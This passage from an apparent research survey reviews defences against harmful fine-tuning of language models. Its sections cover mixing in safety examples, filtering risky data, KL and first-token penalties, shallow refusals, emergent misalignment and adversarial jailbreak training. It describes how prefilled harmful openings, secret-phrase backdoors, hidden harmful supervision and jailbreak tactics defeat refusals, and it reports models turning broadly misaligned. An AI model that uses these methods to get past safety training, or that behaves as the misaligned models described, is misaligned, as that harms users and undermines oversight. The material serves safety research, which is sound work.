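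Another variant attaches a secret phrase to the safety examples, and the provider adds the same phrase to prompts when the model is in use. With only 1% safety examples, this variant kept the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca to 3.67%. It suits a fine-tuning service, where the provider controls the prompt, but not a model that customers download.

### Mixing compared with alternating

A trainer can alternate between training steps on safety examples and steps on the task, instead of mixing the two kinds of data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Lisa*, using a Llama-2-7B model that they had first trained on safe answers from BeaverTails, a large public dataset of harmful requests and answers. The task was to classify the sentiment of short texts, and up to 30% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful.

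Averaged over five proportions of harmful fine-tuning data, the model gave harmful answers to 48.3% of test requests with no defence, 43.3% with mixing and 46.1% with alternation. Alternation beat mixing on maths problems for all three models tested, but only by one to three points, so neither method has a clear advantage. *Lisa* combines alternation with a drift penalty that keeps the weights close to where they were at the end of the previous phase. Adding the penalty lowered the average harmful rate to 39.6%, so it reduced harmful answers by about three times as much as alternation alone did.

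The split of steps between the safety and task phases made more difference. With 10% harmful data, the rate was 48.4% when each cycle had 100 safety steps and 900 task steps, and 37.3% when it had 900 safety steps and 100 task steps. Part of this drop may come from spending fewer steps on the harmful data, since every cycle had 1,000 steps.

When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, none of these methods helped. The rate was 34.6% without a defence and between 33.8% and 34.9% with one. But the rate was already 34.0% after training on safety data alone, so the harmless task had done almost no damage that a defence could prevent. Because its starting rate was high, this model does not represent commercial chat models well.

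### Good and bad sources of safety examples

This early work focuses mainly on the share of safety examples. *DataRx* held the share fixed at one safety example for every 100 task examples and varied the source of the safety examples. It fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, from maths to translation. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the tasks and three test sets. "Ranked" examples were chosen by a scoring method described below.

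| Model | No safety examples | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, ranked | Aegis, random | Aegis, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.24% | 59.23% | 13.70% | 7.50% | 4.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.06% | 50.08% | 12.29% | 13.77% | 4.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.75% | 88.31% | 62.43% | 37.77% | 29.96% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, while the same number from Aegis, another public safety dataset, made all three safer. On one commonsense reasoning task, BeaverTails examples raised Llama's rate from 16.47% to 79.18%. (A later table in the paper gives 17.19% instead of 13.70% for Llama with ranked BeaverTails examples, so small differences deserve little weight.)

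The likely cause is that some of the "safe" answers in BeaverTails are not refusals. One complies with a request about slipping an insect into someone's food. A baseline that kept only refusals and then sampled evenly across types of harm lowered Llama's average from 59.23% to 27.89%. That is more than two-thirds of the improvement the ranking method achieved, so much of the benefit of careful selection may come from removing bad answers. The baseline still did worse than using no safety examples, so bad answers may not be the whole explanation.

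Safety examples chosen from a good dataset can still work poorly. When the researchers picked the longest answers in Aegis, Llama's rate was 53.74%, compared with 7.50% for randomly chosen answers. They suggest that refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, so extra length adds little.

The benefit also varied by task. Random Aegis examples cut Mistral's rate to between 16% and 32% on five of the tasks, but left it at 80.71% after training on code and 66.67% after training on translation, almost unchanged from the rates without safety examples. An average over tasks would therefore badly mislead a developer who fine-tunes on code.

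*DataRx* varied the share of safety examples only for the maths task. On that task, adding more examples sometimes raised attack success, with both Aegis and BeaverTails. Over-refusal generally rose as attack success fell.

### Which examples protect best

The ranking method in *DataRx* assumes that a model learns most from safety examples it currently gets wrong. A small experiment tested this by sorting harmful requests by whether the model already refused them, then pairing every request with the same one-sentence refusal. On all three models, the requests that the model had answered unsafely gave better protection than those it had refused. Because the paired refusals were identical, their quality can't explain the difference.

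The full method replaces this yes-or-no split with a score based on activations. At each layer $l$, it computes the average activation for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers. A request $x$ with an answer $y$ then gets a refusal score $s^l(x,y)$, which is its cosine similarity to the refusal average minus its cosine similarity to the harmful average. The value of a safety example is the gap between its own answer and the one the model would give, averaged over $L$ layers:

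$$\text{value}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[s^l(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - s^l(x, y_{\text{model}})\right]$$

For a request about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.140. The model's own answer warned against the idea but scored −0.100, so the example's value was the difference between the two, 0.240. Including the model's own answer in the score helped. With 100 Aegis examples, Llama's attack success rate was 0.67% when examples were ranked by this difference and 3.36% when they were ranked by the dataset's answer alone.

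Developers can also select safety examples earlier, when they first train a model to refuse. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu et al., 2025) gives each safety example a weight, then simulates one training step on the weighted examples and one on harmful data. It adjusts the weights so that the model still predicts held-out refusals well once the harmful step is done. The examples with the highest weights become the training set.

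Selecting which safety examples to use reduced harmful answers only slightly in experiments by Liu and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 examples chosen from the 11,604 in BeaverTails, then fine-tuned it on maths problems with up to 30% harmful data. The average rate of harmful answers was 61.6%, compared with 65.1% for 5,000 random examples and 62.1% for the full set. With a different safety dataset, the three averages were between 26% and 30%, so the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of examples within it. The selection took 3.9 hours and saved 1.7 hours of safety training, so it saves time overall only if the developer reuses the chosen examples.

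Hsiung and colleagues proposed a simpler rule for this first stage, which is to use safety examples that are unlike the later fine-tuning task. They reasoned that a narrow task can easily overwrite refusals learned from similar prompts. They measured similarity by the cosine between activations and compared 5,000 of the most similar examples, 5,000 random ones and 5,000 of the least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rates of harmful answers were 44.67% with the most similar examples, 41.33% with the random ones and 39.67% with the least similar. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rates were 39.00%, 36.67% and 35.67%, in the same order.

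The order was as predicted, but the gaps were small: three points is only about ten answers on a test of this size. One exception came after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, when the least similar set did worst, at 69.67% compared with 67.00% for the most similar. Using all 7,774 safety examples protected better than any selection of 5,000, with rates of 32.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.67% after fine-tuning on the summaries.

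Liu and colleagues tested the same rule on two datasets. On BeaverTails, choosing the least similar examples gave an average rate of 76.7%, almost 12 points worse than random choice, and on the second dataset it made no difference. The results of the two studies may differ because Hsiung and colleagues had replaced the BeaverTails answers with ones from Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the original answers vary in quality, a rule based only on similarity could select many of the bad ones. Neither study tested this explanation, and for now the rule is not reliable enough to use.

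The rule may even be reversed when the safety examples are part of the fine-tuning data. One baseline in *DataRx* used a language model to rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the task. With Aegis, the rewritten examples worked better than random ones for all three models, lowering Qwen's rate from 13.77% to 9.59% and Mistral's from 37.77% to 30.14%. Safety examples that resemble the task may be useful during fine-tuning, even if their effect is easy to overwrite when they are used beforehand.

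### Removing risky task examples

A trainer can also remove the most damaging task examples instead of adding refusals. Toxicity filters are little use for this when the data are harmless, so *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looks for answers that would push the model towards compliance in general. It computes a compliance direction, which is the mean activation when a model answers harmful requests minus the mean when it refuses them. It then scores each training example by how much further its answer lies along that direction than the model's own answer would. The activation at the end of the prompt is used as an approximation of the model's own answer.

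They removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 examples and fine-tuned on the rest. These are the attack success rates on one test set of direct harmful requests:

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
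| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

(The table omits Qwen with Dolly because several of the published figures for it are identical to those for Llama-3 with Dolly, which suggests a copying error.)

Filtering helped in every case. The smaller dataset alone does not explain this, because removing 20% of the data by the weakest rival method lowered the rate for Llama-3.1 with Alpaca only to 58.25%. But four of the five filtered models were still much less safe than the original models. The damage evidently does not come only from a small set of bad examples, so a trainer who filters would probably still need safety examples or some other defence.

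Filters that judge whole examples can also miss harmful material that someone deliberately hides in the data. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) built training examples with harmful material inside otherwise ordinary task content. Two classifiers that providers might use as filters blocked far fewer of these examples than openly harmful ones.

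This defence compares the probabilities that two reference models give each token. One model is safe, and the other has had its safety training deliberately broken. If the broken model gives a token a much higher probability than the safe one does, the method almost stops training on that token. When harmful examples were hidden among maths problems, this cut the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 42.2% to 1.3%, compared with 22.7% for *Lisa*, and maths accuracy fell only from 40.6% to 38.1%. It was much less effective when they were hidden among dialogue summaries, with attack success rates of 48.7% for Llama and 75.4% for Gemma 3 4B. The method also depends on the broken model having learned the kinds of harm that appear in the data.

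### Controls, test prompts and over-refusal

Adding safety examples increases the number of refusals in the data, but it also adds training steps and dilutes any harmful examples in the task data. The cleanest control would add the same number of ordinary harmless examples instead. Bianchi and colleagues' result hardly needs this control, because their model had already been trained on 20,000 harmless examples and was still unsafe. The comparison between Aegis and BeaverTails is also informative without it, since equal numbers of added examples had opposite effects. The comparisons in *Lisa* are harder to interpret, because the methods differ in how they divide training between safety and task data.

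The source of the test requests matters as well. The table shows how the studies of safety examples differ on this and on over-refusal.

| Study | Test requests | Over-refusal measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | From other sources | Yes, on 50 prompts |
| Huang and colleagues | Same dataset as the safety examples | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Same dataset as the main safety examples | No |
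| Hsiung and colleagues | Separate test set | No |
| *DataRx* | Three separate test sets | For one task of seven |

A shared source probably inflates the results in two of these studies, but the lack of over-refusal rates is a bigger problem. Task accuracy can't substitute for them, because a model can classify sentiment perfectly and still refuse a harmless question about medicines.

Tests that use only plain harmful requests can also miss damage. In a second experiment, An and colleagues added refusals of plain harmful requests to data that also contained hidden harmful material. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 1.8% of harmful requests presented alone, but 85.5% of those presented with a maths problem. The safety examples had taught the model to refuse requests in the format that standard tests use, but not in the format of its task. Developers who rely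 on safety mixing therefore need to test harmful requests both alone and in the task's format.

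## Experiments on limiting how far fine-tuning moves a model

A trainer can limit how far fine-tuning moves a model by using a drift penalty instead of adding safety examples. The penalty is a loss term that grows as the model's outputs, activations or weights move away from those of the original model. *Lisa* penalised changes in the weights, but most later work penalises changes in the outputs.

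### The KL penalty

At each token position, both the original model $\theta_0$ and the model in training $\theta$ give every possible next token $v$ a probability. The KL divergence measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}) = \sum_v p_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\theta_0}(v)}$$

It is zero when the models agree exactly and positive otherwise. (Some papers swap the two distributions.) The trainer averages it over token positions and adds it to the task loss with a weight $\lambda$:

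$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

With LoRA this costs little memory, because switching off the added matrices gives back the original model.

The penalty's weakness is that it applies to every change, wanted or not. Suppose the first word of the original model's reply to a harmful request is "I" (the start of a refusal) with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. If fine-tuning moves both probabilities to 0.5, the divergence is 0.51. The divergence is the same if the model originally begins contract summaries with "Here" (0.9) or "The" (0.1) and the customer's data move these probabilities to 0.5 each, even though the first change damages safety and the second is part of the task. Adjusting $\lambda$ therefore tightens or loosens the limit on both changes.

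Trainers often compute the penalty on the fine-tuning data. If those data contain no harmful requests, the penalty protects refusals only indirectly, through the weights that refusals share with other answers. The penalty also has no effect on the first training step, because the fine-tuned model is still identical to the original, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

### Safety training and the opening of an answer

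A more selective penalty would protect only the part of the output that refusals depend on. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this part is mostly the first few tokens. They reused the 330 harmful requests and the GPT-4 judge from the 2023 study that first demonstrated the damage from fine-tuning.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then forced base models, which have had no safety training, to open every answer with a refusal phrase. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Even a model without safety training usually finishes a refusal that has already begun, so a model could pass ordinary safety tests even if safety training had changed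 only how its answers open.

Qi and colleagues ran harmful answers through the chat and base versions of each model and computed the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when its response was made to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it was made to begin with the first 40.

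The likely reason is that safety training rarely covers such cases. People who write example refusals don't write answers that begin to comply and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings that would receive a low reward.

Fine-tuning changes the first few tokens most. On 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradients were largest at these tokens, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. With harmless data, most of the increase also came early. The rate reached 22.1% after ten steps on dialogue summaries and 13.6% after ten steps on database queries, while full runs of more than 600 steps ended at 25.5% and 14.9%. These early increases fit poorly with the slow start that the fourth-power law predicts, although that law describes the safety loss, not the attack success rate.

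Qi and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning on harmless data may disturb the openings of refusals through large updates at the first few positions. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas task examples usually start with the answer itself, and unlearning the friendly opening takes these large updates.

### A loss that protects the first tokens

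If the damage is concentrated in the opening, a trainer could constrain those tokens tightly and leave the rest almost free. Qi and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The gradient shows how it works. Each token contributes its ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

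$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]\right)$$

This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning raises the training token's probability above its original value. Suppose an answer in the data opens with "Sure", and training has raised that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With $\beta_t = 2$ the weight is 0.02, so the model has almost stopped learning the token. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ it is 0.89. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. They also used a standard warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

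The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before fine-tuning, the rate was at most 1.7% on every test. The last column shows results with $\beta = 2$ for all tokens. The third row is for a model fine-tuned to comply only when a prompt contained a secret phrase, which the test prompts included.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | First tokens constrained | All tokens constrained |
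|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 examples of obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Constraining every token was the safest option, but it made fine-tuning almost useless for maths, where accuracy was 2.1%, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss. Constraining mainly the first five tokens gave 37.4%. Concentrating the constraint on early tokens therefore kept fine-tuning useful, as intended, with a modest drop in performance on maths and a smaller one on the other two harmless tasks.

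The constrained loss was essential against harmful data, but on harmless data warm-up alone achieved nearly all of the improvement. The constraint without warm-up left the rate after training on dialogue summaries at 23.1%, about as bad as ordinary fine-tuning. Like a KL penalty, the constrained loss has no effect at the first step, so a few large early steps can weaken the model's safety before the constraint starts to work. A team that fine-tunes on its own clean data might therefore get most of the benefit from warm-up alone.

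### Examples that begin harmfully and end in a refusal

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the original safety training reach further into the answer. They built what they call safety recovery examples from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and the loss trains it to continue with the refusal:

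$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

The resulting text is incoherent because it breaks off in the middle of complying and refuses. This is a form of adversarial data augmentation, because each example puts the model in a position where it tends to fail and supplies the desired response.

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these triples. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, they gave four-fifths of the loss weight to harmless instructions from Alpaca, paired with answers the model had generated beforehand.

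The divergence from the base model then stayed high much further into harmful answers. When an answer already began with 40 harmful tokens, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The gain was smaller against an automated search for adversarial suffixes, which are strings that make a model comply when added to a request. The success rate of that attack on the 330 requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, though this test does not directly measure over-refusal.

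The deeper refusals also survived harmless fine-tuning better. After training on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. After training on 100 harmful examples, however, the rate for the model with deeper refusals was 55.2%. Adding the first-token constraint reduced it to 5.2%, which was no lower than the original model's rate with the same constraint.

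### Undertrained tokens in later positions

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, tried to explain why safety training has so little effect on later tokens. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they influence everything after them, while the training signal weakens at later positions. They measure what remains unlearned by counting "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model still gives a higher probability than the chat model does.

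Harmful contexts had more of these tokens than harmless ones at every stage, about 45 versus 30 at the start of the answer and 35 versus 25 after 15 tokens. Most were punctuation and formatting, not harmful words. The count is hard to interpret by itself because it was highest at the start, where safety training changes the model most, and because the two models compared came from different Llama releases.

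Bach and colleagues obtained stronger evidence through an intervention. When they lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, the success rate of attacks that supply the first four tokens of the answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by less than two points. They then built a similar correction into training, in which the model learns to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the differences between the chat and base models, with an extra penalty on the base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts.

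This lowered the success rate of attacks that supply a longer harmful opening from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. After later fine-tuning on Dolly, the corrected models gave at most roughly half as many harmful answers as the uncorrected ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the paper also tested the older recovery examples, both methods reduced the rate after fine-tuning from 21.4% to 4.4%, so the newer explanation has not yet led to a clearly better defence.

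The order of the training examples also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divided preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, into stages. Averaged over three models, this approach suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Shallow refusals evidently result from the usual training method and are not inevitable in language models.

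### Retests on newer models

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the first-token constraint on newer models in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, and it did much worse than it had on Llama-2. They fine-tuned with LoRA on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones. When the task was maths, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the constraint had an attack success rate of 80.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 94.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its maths accuracy was 56.0%, slightly below the original model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was fine but the attack success rate was 78.5%. The newer models may not be the cause, because the set-up also differed from the original one in other ways, including the use of LoRA and the amount of data.

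Wang and colleagues constrain particular tokens instead of positions. They compared a chat model with its base version on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, among them "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect. During fine-tuning, they then apply a KL penalty only to these 50 tokens.

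The full method also changes the reference that the penalty compares the new model with. When the original model is given a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer from the training data, it tends to continue the answer because its refusals are shallow. A penalty that pulls the new model towards those predictions offers little protection. Wang and colleagues therefore mix into the reference the original model's predictions when it is given the answer without the request.

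They added the parts one at a time, using news classification with 10% harmful data. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Penalty | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on all tokens | 73.0% |
| Only on the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| With more weight on the most important ones | 51.5% |
| With the mixed reference | 10.5% |
| With less mixing later in the answer | 13.5% |

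Accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 89.3% throughout. The corrected reference improved safety more than limiting the penalty to 50 tokens did, although the paper's title refers to the limit. The study measured task accuracy and attack success, so it would not have detected over-refusal. Over-refusal is a real possibility because the method keeps words like "cannot" likely, and on Llama-3.1-8B the method lowered the attack success rate to 0.0%, below the original model's 9.5%.

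### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that has nothing to do with refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions, such as suggesting self-harm. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task is called emergent misalignment. It is a good test of drift penalties because a good defence has to let the model learn the narrow task while blocking the wider change.

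Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five kinds of defence that a fine-tuning provider could use. They used a variant of LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 90% of each of four datasets. Each dataset had 6,000 subtly harmful answers. One contained insecure code, and the other three contained bad advice on legal, medical and security questions.

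The first defence is a KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, computed on the fine-tuning data. The second, LDIFS, penalises the squared distance between activations:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|x_\theta - x_{\theta_0}\|_2^2$$

Here $x_\theta$ concatenates the activations from every fifth layer at all token positions. The penalty treats all these activations alike, unlike penalties that target only activations related to refusal.

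Preventive steering works in a less obvious way, by adding the unwanted trait during training. The researchers first have the model answer questions under one system prompt that asks for evil behaviour and another that asks for helpfulness. The difference between the average activations, $e^l$ at layer $l$, serves as a direction for evil. Throughout fine-tuning they add a multiple of it to the activations,

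$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \alpha\, e^l$$

and afterwards they take it away. Because the added vector already makes harmful answers more likely, the weights need to change less in that direction to fit the harmful data.

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through the wording of a prompt. As a harmless example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a system prompt stating that the model always speaks Spanish. Without that prompt, the fine-tuned model answered in English, though still often in capitals. The prompt had already made Spanish likely, so training did little to shift the weights towards using Spanish in general. In the same way, a training prompt that described the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models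 still learned the narrow behaviour. The content of the prompt was crucial, as one that discussed writing code but did not mention the errors had no such effect. A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), found that prompts which bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards.

The last defence mixes in ordinary harmless examples, equal to 5% of the task data, from a public dataset. Kaczér and colleagues either drew them at random or ranked them with the help of models they had deliberately misaligned on the other three datasets. An example $d$ scores highly if its answer is much less likely under the misaligned models than under the aligned one:

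$$s_d = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

Each $L$ is an average loss per token, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ stops examples with a very low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. An answer with losses of 1.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.5. Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals, which seemed to make the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the final version, Interleaving++, leaves them out.

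### Results of the comparison

A smaller GPT-4o model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. Broad misalignment is the misaligned share of answers to 24 general questions, and narrow misalignment is the share on held-out questions from the training domain. A high narrow score is good because it shows that the defence still lets a model learn from its training data. The table shows averages across the four datasets.

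| Defence | Broad misalignment, 7B | Incoherent, 7B | Narrow misalignment, 7B | Broad misalignment, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 4.5% |
| Random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 5.2% |
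| Ranked examples | 2.3% | 17.0% | 36.4% | 11.3% |
| Ranked, refusals removed | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 4.5% |
| Random prompts, model's own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 5.1% |

LDIFS had no effect at any strength tested. The KL penalty and preventive steering removed most of the broad misalignment, but they also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. On the medical data, broad misalignment was 19.8% and narrow misalignment 51.7% without the KL penalty. These fell to 1.6% and 35.8% at $\lambda = 0.1$, and to 0.0% and 0.8% at $\lambda = 1$, where the model had learned almost nothing from its data.

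Kaczér and colleagues conclude that Interleaving++ is the best method overall. The results on the 7B model support this, but it is less clear how much the ranking contributes. Ranking alone did no better than random choice on the 7B model and much worse on the 32B model. It helped only after the refusals were removed, and even then the final version barely beat random examples on the 32B model. Each score also comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point mean little.

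The ranking helped more with coherence. When the random examples added were equal to 20% of the task data, 29.6% of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 18.1% with no defence and 12.8% with the ranked and filtered examples. Adding random prompts paired with the original model's own answers also avoided this rise in incoherence, and it requires no misaligned models. On the 32B model at the 5% level, 1.8% of answers were incoherent with this method, compared with 7.7% for Interleaving++.

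The outcome measure is also open to some doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models could again switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Part of the benefit from mixed-in examples could have a similar cause.

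### Failures on harmless tasks

The KL penalty failed most strikingly on an artificial task, a set of algebra problems that Kaczér and colleagues wrote using symbols with changed meanings. For example, a plus sign could mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as with no training. The original model gives almost all the probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, and the penalty becomes very large if the fine-tuned model gives any other answer a high probability. None of the other defences had this problem.

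However, the KL penalty did not reduce performance on a realistic task unlike the model's earlier training. On questions in Faroese, which the original model never answered correctly, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6%. The penalty may therefore be a serious obstacle only when a new task contradicts what the model already does.

Preventive steering worked well on both of these tasks but failed in reinforcement learning. Without steering, reinforcement learning on maths problems raised a 3B model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak steering vector, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with the strength used in the other experiments it fell to 38.3%. This is probably because the model learns from answers it generates itself, and a model steered towards evil generates few good ones. Inoculation prompting and mixed-in examples did not slow learning,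 while a KL penalty of 0.1 lowered final accuracy to 87.7%.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found the KL penalty less effective. In each of nine set-ups, the training data showed one wanted and one unwanted trait, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment, and the aim was for only the wanted trait to carry over to new prompts. The KL penalty did worst overall, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each set-up, though the confidence intervals were wide. They computed the penalty on neutral prompts, where it held back both traits. Kaczér and colleagues tested narrow learning only within the training domain, which is an easier test for a method that limits generalisation.

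The same study finds that inoculation prompting requires a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour, which limits its use on safety-trained models. When the unwanted trait was hate speech, the model refused to produce it even under the training prompt, and inoculation failed to suppress it afterwards. Riché and colleagues had more success with a small LoRA module trained on the bad trait, which they attached during fine-tuning and then removed.

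### Protection that ends with the penalty

Some of these methods hide the unwanted behaviour without removing it, so a test under the default system prompt would miss it. Tan and colleagues found that certain system prompts could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. Riché and colleagues got the same result with prompts that only shared keywords or structure with the training prompt, or that negated it.

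The protection a KL penalty provides can also disappear quickly. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spread after very little further training without it. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to general misalignment being an easier solution for a model to learn than narrow misalignment, because it takes a smaller change in the weights and is more stable. The penalty keeps the model away from that easier solution only while it is applied.

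The timing of a penalty therefore matters. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a KL penalty that weakens during training, as a defence against traits that pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. Weakening the penalty leaves more room to learn the task, but Soligo and colleagues' result suggests that the last, weakly penalised steps need particular scrutiny. A provider that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly would have to apply the penalty every time.

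## Experiments on training with adversarial prompts

Most of the safety examples described so far are plain harmful requests. People often disguise harmful requests, for instance as fiction or as part of a research project, and a model that refuses the plain version may answer the disguised one. Qi and colleagues applied adversarial data augmentation to the opening of an answer in their safety recovery examples, while the experiments below apply it to the prompt by training on disguised requests.

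A developer can train on a fixed collection of adversarial prompts, written by people or generated by a language model, or keep a pool of prompts and improve them against the model as it trains. A developer can also train an attacker, a model that learns to write jailbreaks while the defended model learns to resist them. Supporters of all these approaches hope the defended model will learn a general rule instead of a separate fix for each attack. The coverage model, however, predicts little protection against attacks unlike the training prompts. The experiments mostly test jailbreaks straight after training, so they don't show whether the protection survives further fine-tuning.

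### WildJailbreak, a fixed collection

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gathered about 16,850 prompts from real conversations between users and chatbots that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 identified the tactics in these prompts, such as adding a disclaimer or presenting the harm as humour, and clustering reduced them to about 5,700 distinct tactics.

The researchers used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers. To make an adversarial harmful example, a language model rewrites a plain harmful request using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Filters discard rewrites that drift off topic or lose their harmful intent, and the refusal written for the plain request becomes the answer. The same process turns harmless requests into adversarial harmless prompts, which look like jailbreaks but contain no harmful request,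 and these get helpful answers. The dataset also includes the plain harmful and harmless requests. Training is ordinary fine-tuning on the shuffled data, and the prompts stay fixed throughout.

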